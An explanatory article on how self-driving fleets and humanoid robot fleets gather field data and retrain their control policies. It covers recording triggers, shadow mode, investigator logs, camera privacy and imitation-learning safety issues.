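# Retraining robots on their own field data: safety lessons from self-driving fleets

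## How cars and robots learn from their own fleets

Self-driving cars and general-purpose robots both run on learned software, which their makers improve with recordings from machines already at work. In a fleet of cars, the onboard computers store sensor data and a record of what each car did. Engineers retrain a shared model on those records and send the new model to every car, and the cars then record data for the next round of training. Self-driving companies have run this cycle, called the data loop, for a decade. Makers of humanoid and other general-purpose robots now run it too, with large models and sometimes with new versions reaching the robots within hours.

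The loop makes safety harder to establish. A lift behaves much the same ten years after its first inspection, so the inspector's findings stay useful. Retraining changes some of a car's behaviour, so earlier findings may no longer apply. The new version may handle roadworks better than the old one but school crossings worse. Engineers call such a loss a regression, and the car's good behaviour at roadworks doesn't reveal it. What keeps a machine safe if its behaviour changes with every retraining, and how much of what self-driving companies have learned about this can robot makers use?

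### What changes when a machine learns

Retraining changes the policy, the learned program that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a robot's policy as π(A | o), the probability of a short run of upcoming movements A given o, which is the current camera images, a worded instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. The rule linking o to A is learned in training rather than written by an engineer, and it is stored in a network that has between 3 and 7 billion adjustable numbers in most recent robot models. Since the same numbers are used in every situation, an adjustment meant to fix one behaviour can disturb another that nobody was watching.

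Imitation learning sets those numbers by copying people. A human drives the car, or steers the robot's arms by remote control, and the training process adjusts the policy until its output matches what the human did. This works well in situations close to the recorded examples. But a policy that strays a little from the human's path soon encounters scenes for which it has no example, makes a larger error, and strays further. This problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it now encounters.

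In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a robot study, defines the quantity to maximise as J(θ) = E[y(τ)], the average score over many attempts τ by a policy with settings θ, where the score y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method can find solutions that no demonstrator showed, but it doesn't account for anything the score leaves out. This score doesn't record how hard the robot gripped or how close its elbow came to a bystander.

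The large robot models discussed here are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn camera images and natural-language instructions into robot movements. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot recordings, about 10,000 hours of them for one well-known model, π0. The web training helps a robot recognise objects and understand instructions that its own recordings never covered, but it does not make the robot dependable. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Many of these models also compute only a few times a second, while the arms need commands tens of times a second. The model therefore issues movements in batches, and during each batch the robot may be acting on a slightly old image.

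### Once round Waymo's loop

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in US cities, describes its data loop step by step in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. If, for example, a car waits too long behind a delivery van and then pulls out sharply, a program called the Critic flags the episode in the driving logs, whether or not a passenger complained. Waymo then generates better versions of the episode, perhaps with an earlier and gentler lane change, and uses them to train its driving software, called the Driver. It tests the retrained Driver on the same problem in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault is gone. Waymo puts the new version on the road only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

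The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the surroundings react to the software being tested. In a replay of a fixed recording, the car behind keeps its recorded speed even if the Driver now brakes earlier, so the test may show a crash that would never happen or miss one that would. The same simulator also runs a second, faster cycle in which the Driver learns by reinforcement, through rewards and penalties for its actions, without its mistakes putting real road users at risk.

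The models that learn best are too large to run in a car. Waymo therefore trains big "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. A student model drives the car, and it needs its own testing because it may not reproduce everything the teacher does.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* reports that the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation, which leaves human engineers free for the hardest cases. Without a discerning Critic, the company says, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". That risk deserves more weight than Waymo gives it, because the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all descend from one foundation model. If that model is poor at noticing low trailer hitches, for example, the Driver could hit one, the Simulator could leave them out, and the Critic could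 approve the result. Waymo also feeds reports from riders and local communities into the loop, and these matter partly because they come from outside the model. Neither post gives figures for how many flagged episodes turn out to be real faults or how often a fix fails its test.

### Driverless fleets and supervised fleets

Waymo's cars use an automated driving system (ADS), software that does all the driving within stated conditions. Most Teslas with the Full Self-Driving package have driver assistance, which a human must supervise. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to the supervised version in the third quarter of 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). Cars with the supervised version had covered more than 160 million kilometres in nine EU countries alone. Tesla's driverless taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres, roughly a hundredth of Waymo's driverless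 distance.

The two kinds of fleet produce different data. A supervised fleet is enormous and goes wherever its owners go, so it covers a great variety of roads. It also records interventions, when the human takes over or corrects the machine, and these are natural training examples. But an intervention changes what happens next, so the record shows that the driver grew uneasy, not whether the car would have crashed otherwise. A stretch without interventions is also ambiguous, since the driver may have been satisfied or may have been looking at a phone.

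When nobody sits at the wheel, the car's records include the consequences of the software's own choice. Waymo argues that driverless operation reveals situations that human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over", and that no amount of supervised driving can replace it. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells driverless rides and competes with Tesla, but the reasoning holds up. The drawback is that no human driver is there to catch a mistake before it affects the public. Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual mileage it once relied on.

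Robot data will need the same distinction between supervised and unsupervised operation. A humanoid with a remote operator ready to take over produces records like a supervised Tesla's, and a good success rate in those records is weak evidence of how well the robot will work alone.

### The robot fleets of late 2026

Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary a lot. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one research firm's total of 19,100 worldwide, another's of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 for the year through the end of September, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

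Shipment numbers are a poor measure of how much useful experience robots gather. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, performance, research and data production, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. A robot hired out to dance at a shopping centre produces plenty of recordings, but few of them would help a robot pack a box. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot company LinkerBot, that the number of humanoids actually working is in the low thousands.

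AgiBot, a Chinese company, has the largest fleet by most counts. It shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 according to Counterpoint, or just over 8,600 according to IDC. The company says it had built 20,000 by September (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Many are small models for entertainment. Its larger G2 robots work in groups on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts.

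Figure, in California, is much smaller and makes bolder claims about its data loop. By late April 2026 it had produced over 350 of its third-generation humanoids, which went to its own research groups, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses. The company says a larger fleet generates more data for Helix, the AI model that controls its robots, and that it can send new behaviours to every robot at once. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, has spoken of robots that learn in the market every day and share what they learn with the whole fleet. However, Shimabukuro (2026), in *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids*, found no published evidence of any system that synchronises working robots in real time. New versions still go through data collection, retraining and distribution.

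Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid at its Fremont plant in October 2026, without disclosing how many it had made, and expects to deliver to other companies around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands, durability and AI as the unsolved parts. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports Elon Musk's concession that Optimus has no equivalent of the car fleet to gather its training data. People bought Teslas to drive them, so the cars collected data even while the software was poor, but nobody buys a humanoid that cannot yet do anything. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). The robots would gain real experience there, though in surroundings that Tesla arranged.

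The American company Agility Robotics has a long commercial record, but its working fleet appears to be tiny. Its stock-market filing shows nine committed facilities, three robots at its flagship customer and revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. Shimabukuro includes Agility's Digit robot among those that learn from fleet data, but gives no results. 1X and Weave Robotics put robots into private homes and have people operate them remotely when they cannot manage a task. These interventions are similar to those in supervised cars.

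Most of these statements come from the companies and describe an intention or a capability, with no before-and-after comparison. The measured results come from smaller groups of robots under close supervision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, retrained a shared policy on the experience of 16 AgiBot robots, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* did the same with up to 96. Both found clear gains in task success, although the second method sometimes made the policy worse when it used only eight robots. In both studies, people stood by to correct the robots or to label attempts and reset the scene. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports a test published by Figure, in which its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a version trained without the company's dataset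 of human behaviour. This large improvement came from data about people, so it is not evidence for learning from a fleet, and with a 44% failure rate the robot is still some way from working in a home unattended.

### Where robots differ from cars

Because a car does only one job, every mile that Waymo drives in Phoenix adds some evidence that it can drive safely elsewhere, even if the streets differ. A robot may do many jobs, and a thousand hours of folding shirts provide almost no evidence about whether it can safely pour tea. The essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* uses this difference to argue against high hopes for the data loop. To be worth deploying, a robot must succeed at a task roughly 97% to 99.9% of the time, and the easiest way to reach that rate is to constrain the task until little can vary. But a robot in such a controlled setting rarely meets anything new, so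 its data is of little use for learning the next task.

To support this, the essay uses 18 numbers to describe a two-armed mobile robot and six more for each loose object. Allowing only ten values per number gives 10^24 possible arrangements with one object and 10^78 with ten, which is close to the number of atoms in the known universe. The essay acknowledges that most of those arrangements will never matter, and the AgiBot experiments show that a fleet can still get much better at a task it already performs. Homes also keep presenting robots with new situations, so the argument is weaker against household robots, which have the least supervision, than against factory robots.

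Contact also means something different for robots than for cars. When a car touches anything other than the road, it is nearly always a failure, so a jolt in the sensor data marks a record that someone should examine. The AgiBot robots have to touch things to do their work, which includes pushing plugs into power strips, tightening screws, slicing fruit and pouring hot water. Whether a particular touch was right depends on its force, the object, and whether a hand was in the way. A robot can also scald someone without colliding with anything.

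A robotaxi drives on public roads, where other motorists, passengers and police officers may notice what it does. A household robot makes beds and tidies living rooms, so its cameras record private life, and there may be no outside witness if it hurts someone. In a warehouse or factory, the people near a robot are employees who may have had little say in whether to work beside it.

Regulators and companies can also compare robotaxis with licensed human drivers, whose crashes per mile have long been recorded. Waymo claims more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes on that basis. Robots have no comparable baseline. People don't need a licence to load a dishwasher, and it isn't obvious whether exposure, the denominator in a rate of harm, should be counted in hours, tasks or objects handled. The closest comparison in *Learning from Fleet Experience* is with six people who operated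 the same robots remotely. The retrained policies beat them at finishing tasks by an average of 16.7 percentage points, but people are clumsier working through a robot's arms than using their own hands, and the comparison doesn't measure injuries.

Robots' bodies also vary more than cars' do. A robotaxi operator runs a few types of vehicle, all with wheels, brakes and a steering system. The models in Kadam and Parsa's survey control single arms, pairs of arms, humanoids, four-legged robots, drones and wheeled machines, and some models control several of these. A movement that is harmless for a light arm bolted to a table could topple a humanoid or swing a much heavier limb into someone. Even two robots of the same type differ in calibration and wear, which is why the 96-robot study tested its policies on machines that had contributed no training data.

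The last difference may be the most awkward for anyone borrowing directly from driving, because stopping is a less reliable default for a robot than for a car. A car in difficulty can usually slow down, pull over and park. Engineers call the safest stable state that a machine can reach a minimal risk condition. Stopping can be dangerous for a car too, on a fast road or across a fire station's exit, but it is usually the right first move. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto a person. Freezing doesn't put down a kettle the robot is holding, and a gripper that has closed on someone's finger needs to open. Figure says it has built "fallback ladders", software steps by which a robot reduces its performance or recovers from a fault, but it describes them as a way to keep working through non-critical faults. For a critical fault, the safest action depends on what the robot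 is holding and who is standing next to it.

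## Deciding what the fleet records

Engineers can retrain a policy only on the data the fleet sends back, and no fleet can send back everything. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), said the fleet could supply 500 years of driving, more than the company could ever store. He said a random sample would consist mostly of dull highway driving.

Household robots have the same problem. NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for $20,000, has two 8.85-megapixel cameras running at 90 images a second, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. Even at one byte per pixel, the cameras would produce about 23 terabytes over a four-hour battery charge. Compressed a hundredfold, the video would still take more than a day to upload over a 20-megabit home connection. Software on the robot therefore has to select a few moments to keep, usually before anyone has looked at them.

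### How Tesla's cars look for rare cases

A trigger is a rule for saving a clip. The simplest triggers respond to physical events such as hard braking. Others fire when a human takes over or when a prediction is wrong, for instance when the model predicted that a van would stay in its lane and it moved across. CleanTechnica reported from a company event that Tesla's clips in 2021 ran for 45 seconds to a minute and combined video with motion-sensor, GPS and wheel-movement data.

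These rules don't help much when engineers want examples of one particular thing. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent first filed in 2018 and granted in Europe in 2025, describes a way to search the fleet for them. For example, if a car's vision network recognises a ridden bicycle but not one carried on the back of another car, the car may brake for a cyclist who isn't there.

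Engineers begin with perhaps a hundred or a thousand pictures of bicycles on cars, plus other scenes for contrast. They run the pictures through the network that the cars already use and take the output of one of its later layers, which describes each image with features more useful than raw pixels. They then train a small program, called a trigger classifier, to use those features to score any image between −1 and +1. A higher score means the image is more likely to show a bicycle on a car. The classifier needs little computing power because the large network has already extracted the features.

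Tesla can send the classifier to the cars wirelessly without changing the driving software, and collection can begin within minutes. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time. When a score passes a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7, the car checks further conditions. One might be a limit of one upload every 30 minutes, so that a car stuck in traffic behind a bicycle rack doesn't send hundreds of near-identical pictures. If the conditions are met, the car uploads the images with details such as its location, its speed and whether automated driving was on. People throw out the false alarms and label the rest. Engineers then retrain the driving network on the larger collection and send the updated network to the fleet.

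Karpathy acknowledges that a classifier trained on so few examples may miss the object from some angles. As a partial remedy, when enough cars report something at one location, Tesla's server can make every car nearby upload images regardless of their classifier score. That would work for a tyre on a slip road, but not for a bicycle on a moving car, which will be gone when the next Tesla arrives.

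Public accounts suggest that Tesla did much of what the patent describes. Elon Musk was already saying in 2015 that when one Tesla learns something, they all learn it (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*). By 2021 the fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Tesla has since moved to a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration, but in 2025 Elluswamy still listed explicit triggers, small networks for particular scenarios, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what happened.

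Tesla's most recent talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), focuses more on keeping rare cases as a growing library of tests. In one case, a car came too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Neither talk reports how many such cases the triggers miss. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. Its *Diagnosing the Long Tail* describes a data-mining tool that starts from a hypothesis about a rare failure. The company says most developers instead treat failures as isolated clips.

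### What the triggers leave out

Each trigger collects a biased sample. Recording at takeovers captures what the driver noticed, so it misses more when the driver is inattentive. Drivers also take over out of impatience, which gives engineers little information about danger. Crash records leave out near misses, where the software made the same mistake but the cyclist happened to be half a metre further away.

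A trigger based on hard braking records a car that detected a child late, but misses one that never detected the child and drove past at full speed. Two models trained on the same recordings can make the same error, and a trigger based on their disagreement will then miss it. A classifier detects only the hazards that someone has already thought of.

Better software can also weaken a trigger. Tesla's *Article 39* page, which supports the company's requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 74–84% fewer automatic emergency braking activations with supervised Full Self-Driving than in manually driven Teslas. That may well reflect safer driving, but a braking trigger then gathers fewer clips per mile from the software than from people. It can also miss a gentle drift towards a cyclist, because the drift produces no jolt.

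This can badly distort a fleet's record of dangerous events. In one month, a hypothetical fleet's cars face 200 dangerous cut-ins by other vehicles and pass 200 cyclists dangerously closely.

| | Dangerous cut-ins | Dangerously close passes |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 200 |
| Saved by the hard-braking trigger | 175 | 10 |
| Saved only because a human took over | 5 | 25 |
| Total saved | 180 | 35 |
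| Missed | 20 (10%) | 165 (82.5%) |

Engineers who relied on the clips would think cut-ins were five times as common as close passes, and would probably work on cut-ins first. If the next version drives more smoothly and drivers relax, they might take over for close passes only 5 times instead of 25. The number of clips would then fall from 35 to 15, which looks like a 57% improvement, although the cars would still pass 200 cyclists too closely.

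If the engineers knew p, the share of events that their triggers catch, they could correct the count by dividing the number of clips by p. Here 35 ÷ 0.175 gives 200. But they can't learn p from the triggers, because the missed events leave no clips. They can instead estimate the count from a random sample. Suppose the cars passed 10,000 cyclists that month and saved 5% of all their driving, at moments chosen by the clock. The sample would contain about 500 passes, about ten of them dangerous, which scales up to 200. With so few dangerous passes, the estimate could easily be wrong by a third, and storing 5% of all driving is expensive, but the result wouldn't depend on anyone having noticed the danger. Sampling by the clock matters because a car that used its own vision to pick out cyclists would skip those it had failed to detect.

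Robots need this kind of sample even more than cars do. A trigger on unusual force would catch a jammed drawer but not a knife left hanging over the edge of a worktop. A robot working alone in a kitchen also has no driver to take over when something seems wrong, so it records takeovers only while a remote operator is connected.

### Shadow mode without a human to compare

In shadow mode, a new model receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, but another driver controls the machine. The Drive's *Tesla's Autonomy Day Presentation Leaves Biggest Questions Unanswered* describes how Tesla used shadow mode in 2019 for a network that predicts when another car will cut in. Tesla trained the network on labelled examples from the fleet, ran it silently in cars, refined it, and only then let it influence driving. The method suits cut-ins well because each prediction can be checked a few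 seconds later against whether the other car changed lane.

A driving decision is harder to check. If the silent model would have braked and the human didn't, the car follows the human's path and nobody learns what would have happened if it had braked. *VISTA 2.0* (2021), a study built around a driving simulator, calls error against recorded human driving "a very poor indicator" of how well a policy drives. The comparison doesn't capture how the mistakes of a policy trained by imitation can compound. Policies that scored well on the recordings commonly drifted off the road once they had control. Elluswamy gave a similar warning in 2025. Shadow mode is therefore useful for finding cases to examine, but it provides only weak evidence that a model is safe.

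Robots have a more basic difficulty, because usually no human is doing the same task with the same body. A person folding shirts beside the robot has different hands and a different view. Developers have three main substitutes, none of which fully replaces such a person.

Teleoperation is the closest equivalent to running a new driving model in the background while a person drives. An operator steers the robot's arms while the new model computes its own movements from the same cameras, without carrying them out. But many different movements can be right. If the operator takes a mug by the handle and the model would have taken it by the rim, the two hand positions may differ harmlessly by six centimetres. With a knife near someone's fingers, a difference of one centimetre could matter. Developers would do better to compare consequences, such as whether the model's planned path enters the space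 a person occupies. Teleoperated work is also unrepresentative, because companies send operators mainly to tasks the robot can't yet manage.

Replay runs the new model on old recordings. It is cheap and lets engineers test many versions on the same scene. But the recording doesn't change with the new model's actions, which becomes a problem for a robot arm as soon as it touches something. If the new model would have pushed a cup to the left, every later image of the cup is wrong. Tesla uses a learned simulator to generate the missing images, and in 2026 Elluswamy showed it producing video of the Optimus humanoid turning left or right in a factory. Walking is easier to simulate than gripping, where the outcome may depend on friction that no camera can see.

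The remaining option is to run a candidate model silently while the approved version controls the robot, and save the moments when they differ. In a small example from driving, *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one policy drove a test car at up to 15 km/h while separate components judged the risk in the live scene without affecting the controls. Comparing models needs no human and can run all day, although a robot with limited computing power may have to do it later from its logs. A disagreement shows that the behaviour has changed, but not which version is right, and two versions of one model will probably share blind spots.

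The second model is probably the best default for finding useful recordings, with teleoperation as a check on tasks where people are already operating the robot. But developers can learn what the candidate would do after its own first mistake only by letting it act, either in a simulator that responds to its actions or on a robot with someone ready to stop it.

### A log that investigators can use

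Engineers choosing training clips want variety, but an investigator wants a continuous record of one robot around one event, even if no trigger recognised the event. The record needs at least seven things, all timed by the same clock.

| Record | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which policy was running. New versions can arrive within hours, so the maker must also keep the old ones for rerunning. |
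| Instruction | Whether the robot misunderstood the request or understood it and moved badly. The log needs the exact words and any steps the software derived from them. |
| Sensor data | Whether a person or object was visible, and how old the image was when the robot acted on it. |
| Forces | How hard the robot pressed or gripped, and for how long. |
| Commands | Whether the policy ordered the harmful movement or a motor failed to follow a harmless order. |
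| Stop events | What caused a stop, when, and how long the robot took to come to rest. |
| Human inputs | Whether a remote operator, an owner or the policy was in control, and what each person did. |

Most of this takes little storage. NEO has 75 separately controlled directions of movement in its hands, arms, neck, spine and legs. Suppose it logged the commanded position, the actual position and the force for each one a hundred times a second, at four bytes per number. Four hours of operation on one charge would produce about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 23 terabytes of raw video. A robot could reasonably keep weeks of movement data and a much shorter stretch of video. Anyone nearby should also have a simple way to preserve the recent video, because the robot's sensors may miss an injury to a person.

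Under Part 563, the US regulation on event data recorders, a car's crash recorder must save an event if an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. When a two-tonne car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car loses only about 2 km/h, so a recorder with that threshold can miss a fatal collision. Similarly, crushing a person's finger may barely change the load on a heavy robot's motors.

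Crash recorders also store too little data for a robot whose behaviour is learned. The original US standard requires five seconds of speed, throttle and brake data before a crash. In December 2024, the US road-safety agency issued a rule extending this to 20 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, comes closer to what robots need. It requires a record of when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre, and the software version must be identifiable.

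The nearest equivalent for robots is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027. It requires machines to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years. Machines whose behaviour evolves must also keep data for one year on the decisions of any software that performs a safety function. If a separate controller handles emergency stops, a maker could argue that the large model moving the arms performs no safety function, and keep no record of its decisions.

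### Cameras in private places

The recordings that help engineers and investigators can also expose people who never agreed to appear in them. In April 2023 Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared footage from customers' car cameras on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One video showed a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that recordings were anonymous, but former employees said a program they used could show where a recording was made. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions. In its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, Tesla promises not to link camera data with other data that could identify people, but the notice covers only Tesla's own test cars, not customers' cars.

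A similar leak had already happened with robot vacuums. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022 that images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached social media. iRobot had sent the images to the data company Scale AI, whose contract workers labelled them and shared some online. iRobot said that the machines were development models it never sold, that the testers had signed agreements to send it video, and that it would end its relationship with Scale AI. In both cases the leak came from people whose jobs gave them access, so encrypting the upload wouldn't have prevented it.

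For complex chores, a 1X employee can supervise the company's home robot, NEO, remotely at scheduled times. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers must agree to let employees in virtual-reality headsets see through the robot's cameras and control it. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, explained, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* described NEO as on sale but still working under an operator's control.

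1X says that owners choose when operators may connect and can mark areas as off limits, and that its software blurs faces. It also tells customers, in published answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), that it doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Opting out later may achieve little, because once a company has trained a model on someone's data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind", the privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the website, orders and job applications but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, so a buyer would need another document to find out how long 1X keeps the video.

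An owner's consent doesn't cover a visiting friend, a cleaner or a child. Opt-outs also skew the data, because if parents refuse more often than other owners, the fleet will learn least about homes with small children, where robots most need to be careful. Blurring faces can hinder an investigator, who may need to see which way an injured person was looking. A robot could blur all footage before it leaves the house and keep a short unblurred recording locally. The maker could open that recording only with the owner's agreement or a legal order, and each viewing would be logged.

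Governments have begun to worry about where the recordings go. In July 2026 the US communications regulator stopped authorising new foreign-made advanced robots, partly from fear that they could collect sensitive data, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026). Some makers already collect very little data from their robots. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the performance data that its four-legged robot reports excludes images, audio and detailed 3D scans unless the customer takes action to send them. Factories that want images for an accident investigation have to arrange in advance to keep them.

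## Turning field records into training data

The simplest way to learn from a fleet's recordings is to imitate the good human driving or robot operation in them. But small mistakes lead the trained policy into situations where it has no examples to copy.

### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much mistakes can compound when a policy imitates a human demonstrator. Suppose a task takes T decisions, and the policy makes a wrong one with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visited. The first mistake can come at any of the T decisions. It may put the policy in an unfamiliar situation, where it could get every remaining decision wrong, adding up to T more mistakes. The expected number of extra wrong decisions is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T²ε, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the number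 of extra wrong decisions.

In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learned policy takes control, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Engineers add those answers to the training data, retrain and repeat, so the policy learns from the situations its own mistakes create. The limit falls to roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong decision can worsen the outcome if the expert acts from then on.

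An AgiBot robot takes two to three minutes to pack a phone into its box. Its policy plans about a second of movement at a time, so T, the number of decisions in the task, is around 150. Suppose the policy errs once in a thousand decisions, and an expert could correct any error within three decisions.

| Most extra wrong decisions per attempt | 150 decisions | 300 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying alone (T²ε) | 22.5 | 90 |
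| DAgger (uTε) | 0.45 | 0.9 |

These are worst cases, and real policies usually do better. The value of u matters most for safety. If nobody can undo a mistake, as with spilt boiling water, u can be as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears.

When Ross and colleagues tested the idea on a racing game, a policy trained only to copy recorded laps kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps they recorded. A policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

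Letting a half-trained policy drive on a public road is dangerous, so car developers found other ways to train it on mistakes. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia, 2016) describes mounting extra cameras to the left and right of the main one. Their images looked as if the car had drifted, and the engineers paired each image with the steering that would bring the car back. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo, 2018) reports that copying 30 million examples of good driving was not enough. The Waymo team added artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path, and penalized collisions during training.

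Neither technique works well for robots that handle objects. A shifted camera shows fairly accurately what a drifting car would see, but it can't show how a cup would have tipped if the gripper had arrived two centimetres to the left. So robots mostly have to make the mistakes themselves, with a person there to correct them.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagined a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the light can predict the recorded braking almost perfectly. Once in control, it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking starts. Their experiments used games and simple control tasks, where displaying the player's previous action on the screen made policies trained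 by imitation play worse.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla and colleagues, 2019) found that a policy trained on recordings of simulated driving sometimes stopped and failed to start again. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the policy learned that low speed means no acceleration. In some conditions, more recordings made the driving worse. *ChauffeurNet*, by Bansal and colleagues, describes a similar problem. A policy that could see its own recent path tended to continue it without responding to the road, so they removed that path from half of the training examples.

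Robot policies are prone to the same confusion because most of them receive their own joint positions as input. If operators often pause before gripping, a policy may learn that a still arm stays still. Idling is common enough that *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the 96-robot study, counts more than eight seconds without progress as a failure in three of its five tasks. Testing a policy on held-back recordings won't reveal the fault, because the false cue also predicts the actions in those recordings. A correction can help because it shows a still arm starting to move.

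### Corrections from a person on watch

Asking an expert to label every moment is impractical on a real robot. In a variant, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes over when it needs help, and the takeovers become training examples.

*SOP* (2026), an earlier AgiBot study, measured how much such corrections help. For a model trained on half of the available demonstrations, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Those three hours amount to only 12 robot-hours even if four robots practised throughout. In the main experiment, ten robots practised for three hours and reached success rates of 94% to 98% at restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

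*Learning from Fleet Experience* also began with corrections, which raised average success across its five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. The researchers discarded the first moments of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the arms, and skipped the 5–10% of examples that fitted worst. They acknowledged that a poor fit doesn't prove the human was wrong.

With a single robot, the same procedure still helped with arranging flowers and folding clothes, but success at two harder tasks fell sharply, from 63.3% to 1.7% for assembling a stool and from 15.8% to 0.8% for charging a phone. The researchers suspect that the policy adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A household robot that learns only from its owner could have the same problem.

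Correcting robots also takes up people's time, so in *Zetta-RSR*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a software agent make the corrections. The agent first practised in simulation to find where the policy failed, then took over at those points on the real robot. The researchers kept the recoveries that passed an outcome check and trained the policy on them. For one model, average success on five tasks rose from 32.8% to 82.8%, with about six hours of extra human work. However, the agent still took over in about a third of attempts, so the policy had not mastered the tasks on its own. The outcome check also accepts clumsy recoveries that happen to end well.

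### Learning from outcomes

Human corrections are only part of what a fleet records. RECAP, which Amin and colleagues at the robot-software company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, also learns from attempts in which no human intervened. It trains a second network, called a value function, to predict how close the robot is to finishing. If a short run of movements brings the robot closer than the network predicted, RECAP labels it good. The policy trains on both good and bad movements with their labels, and in use it always receives the "good" label. Physical Intelligence reported roughly half as many failures on some of its hardest tasks. RECAP labels every human correction good, even if the operator was careless.

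In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang and colleagues had 16 AgiBot robots keep learning as they worked. Four robots restocked groceries, and the others packed shoes or made tea, juice and cocktails. The researchers first trained the policy on 652.5 hours of older data, about a third of it from failures, including sessions in which people explored ways to fail. The fleet then practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new data. Each episode scored 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise.

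A reward that arrives only at the end of a four-minute task doesn't identify the movements that earned it. A network called a critic therefore estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect from movement a in situation s. Fleet data mix very different outcomes, so the method estimates a whole range of values for each situation instead of an average. It takes a fairly optimistic value from that range, and a more cautious one where the range is wide. The policy then moves towards

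π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π₀ is the original copied policy and λ limits how far the new one may depart from it. Movements with a higher Q become more likely, but a movement that the original would almost never make stays unlikely.

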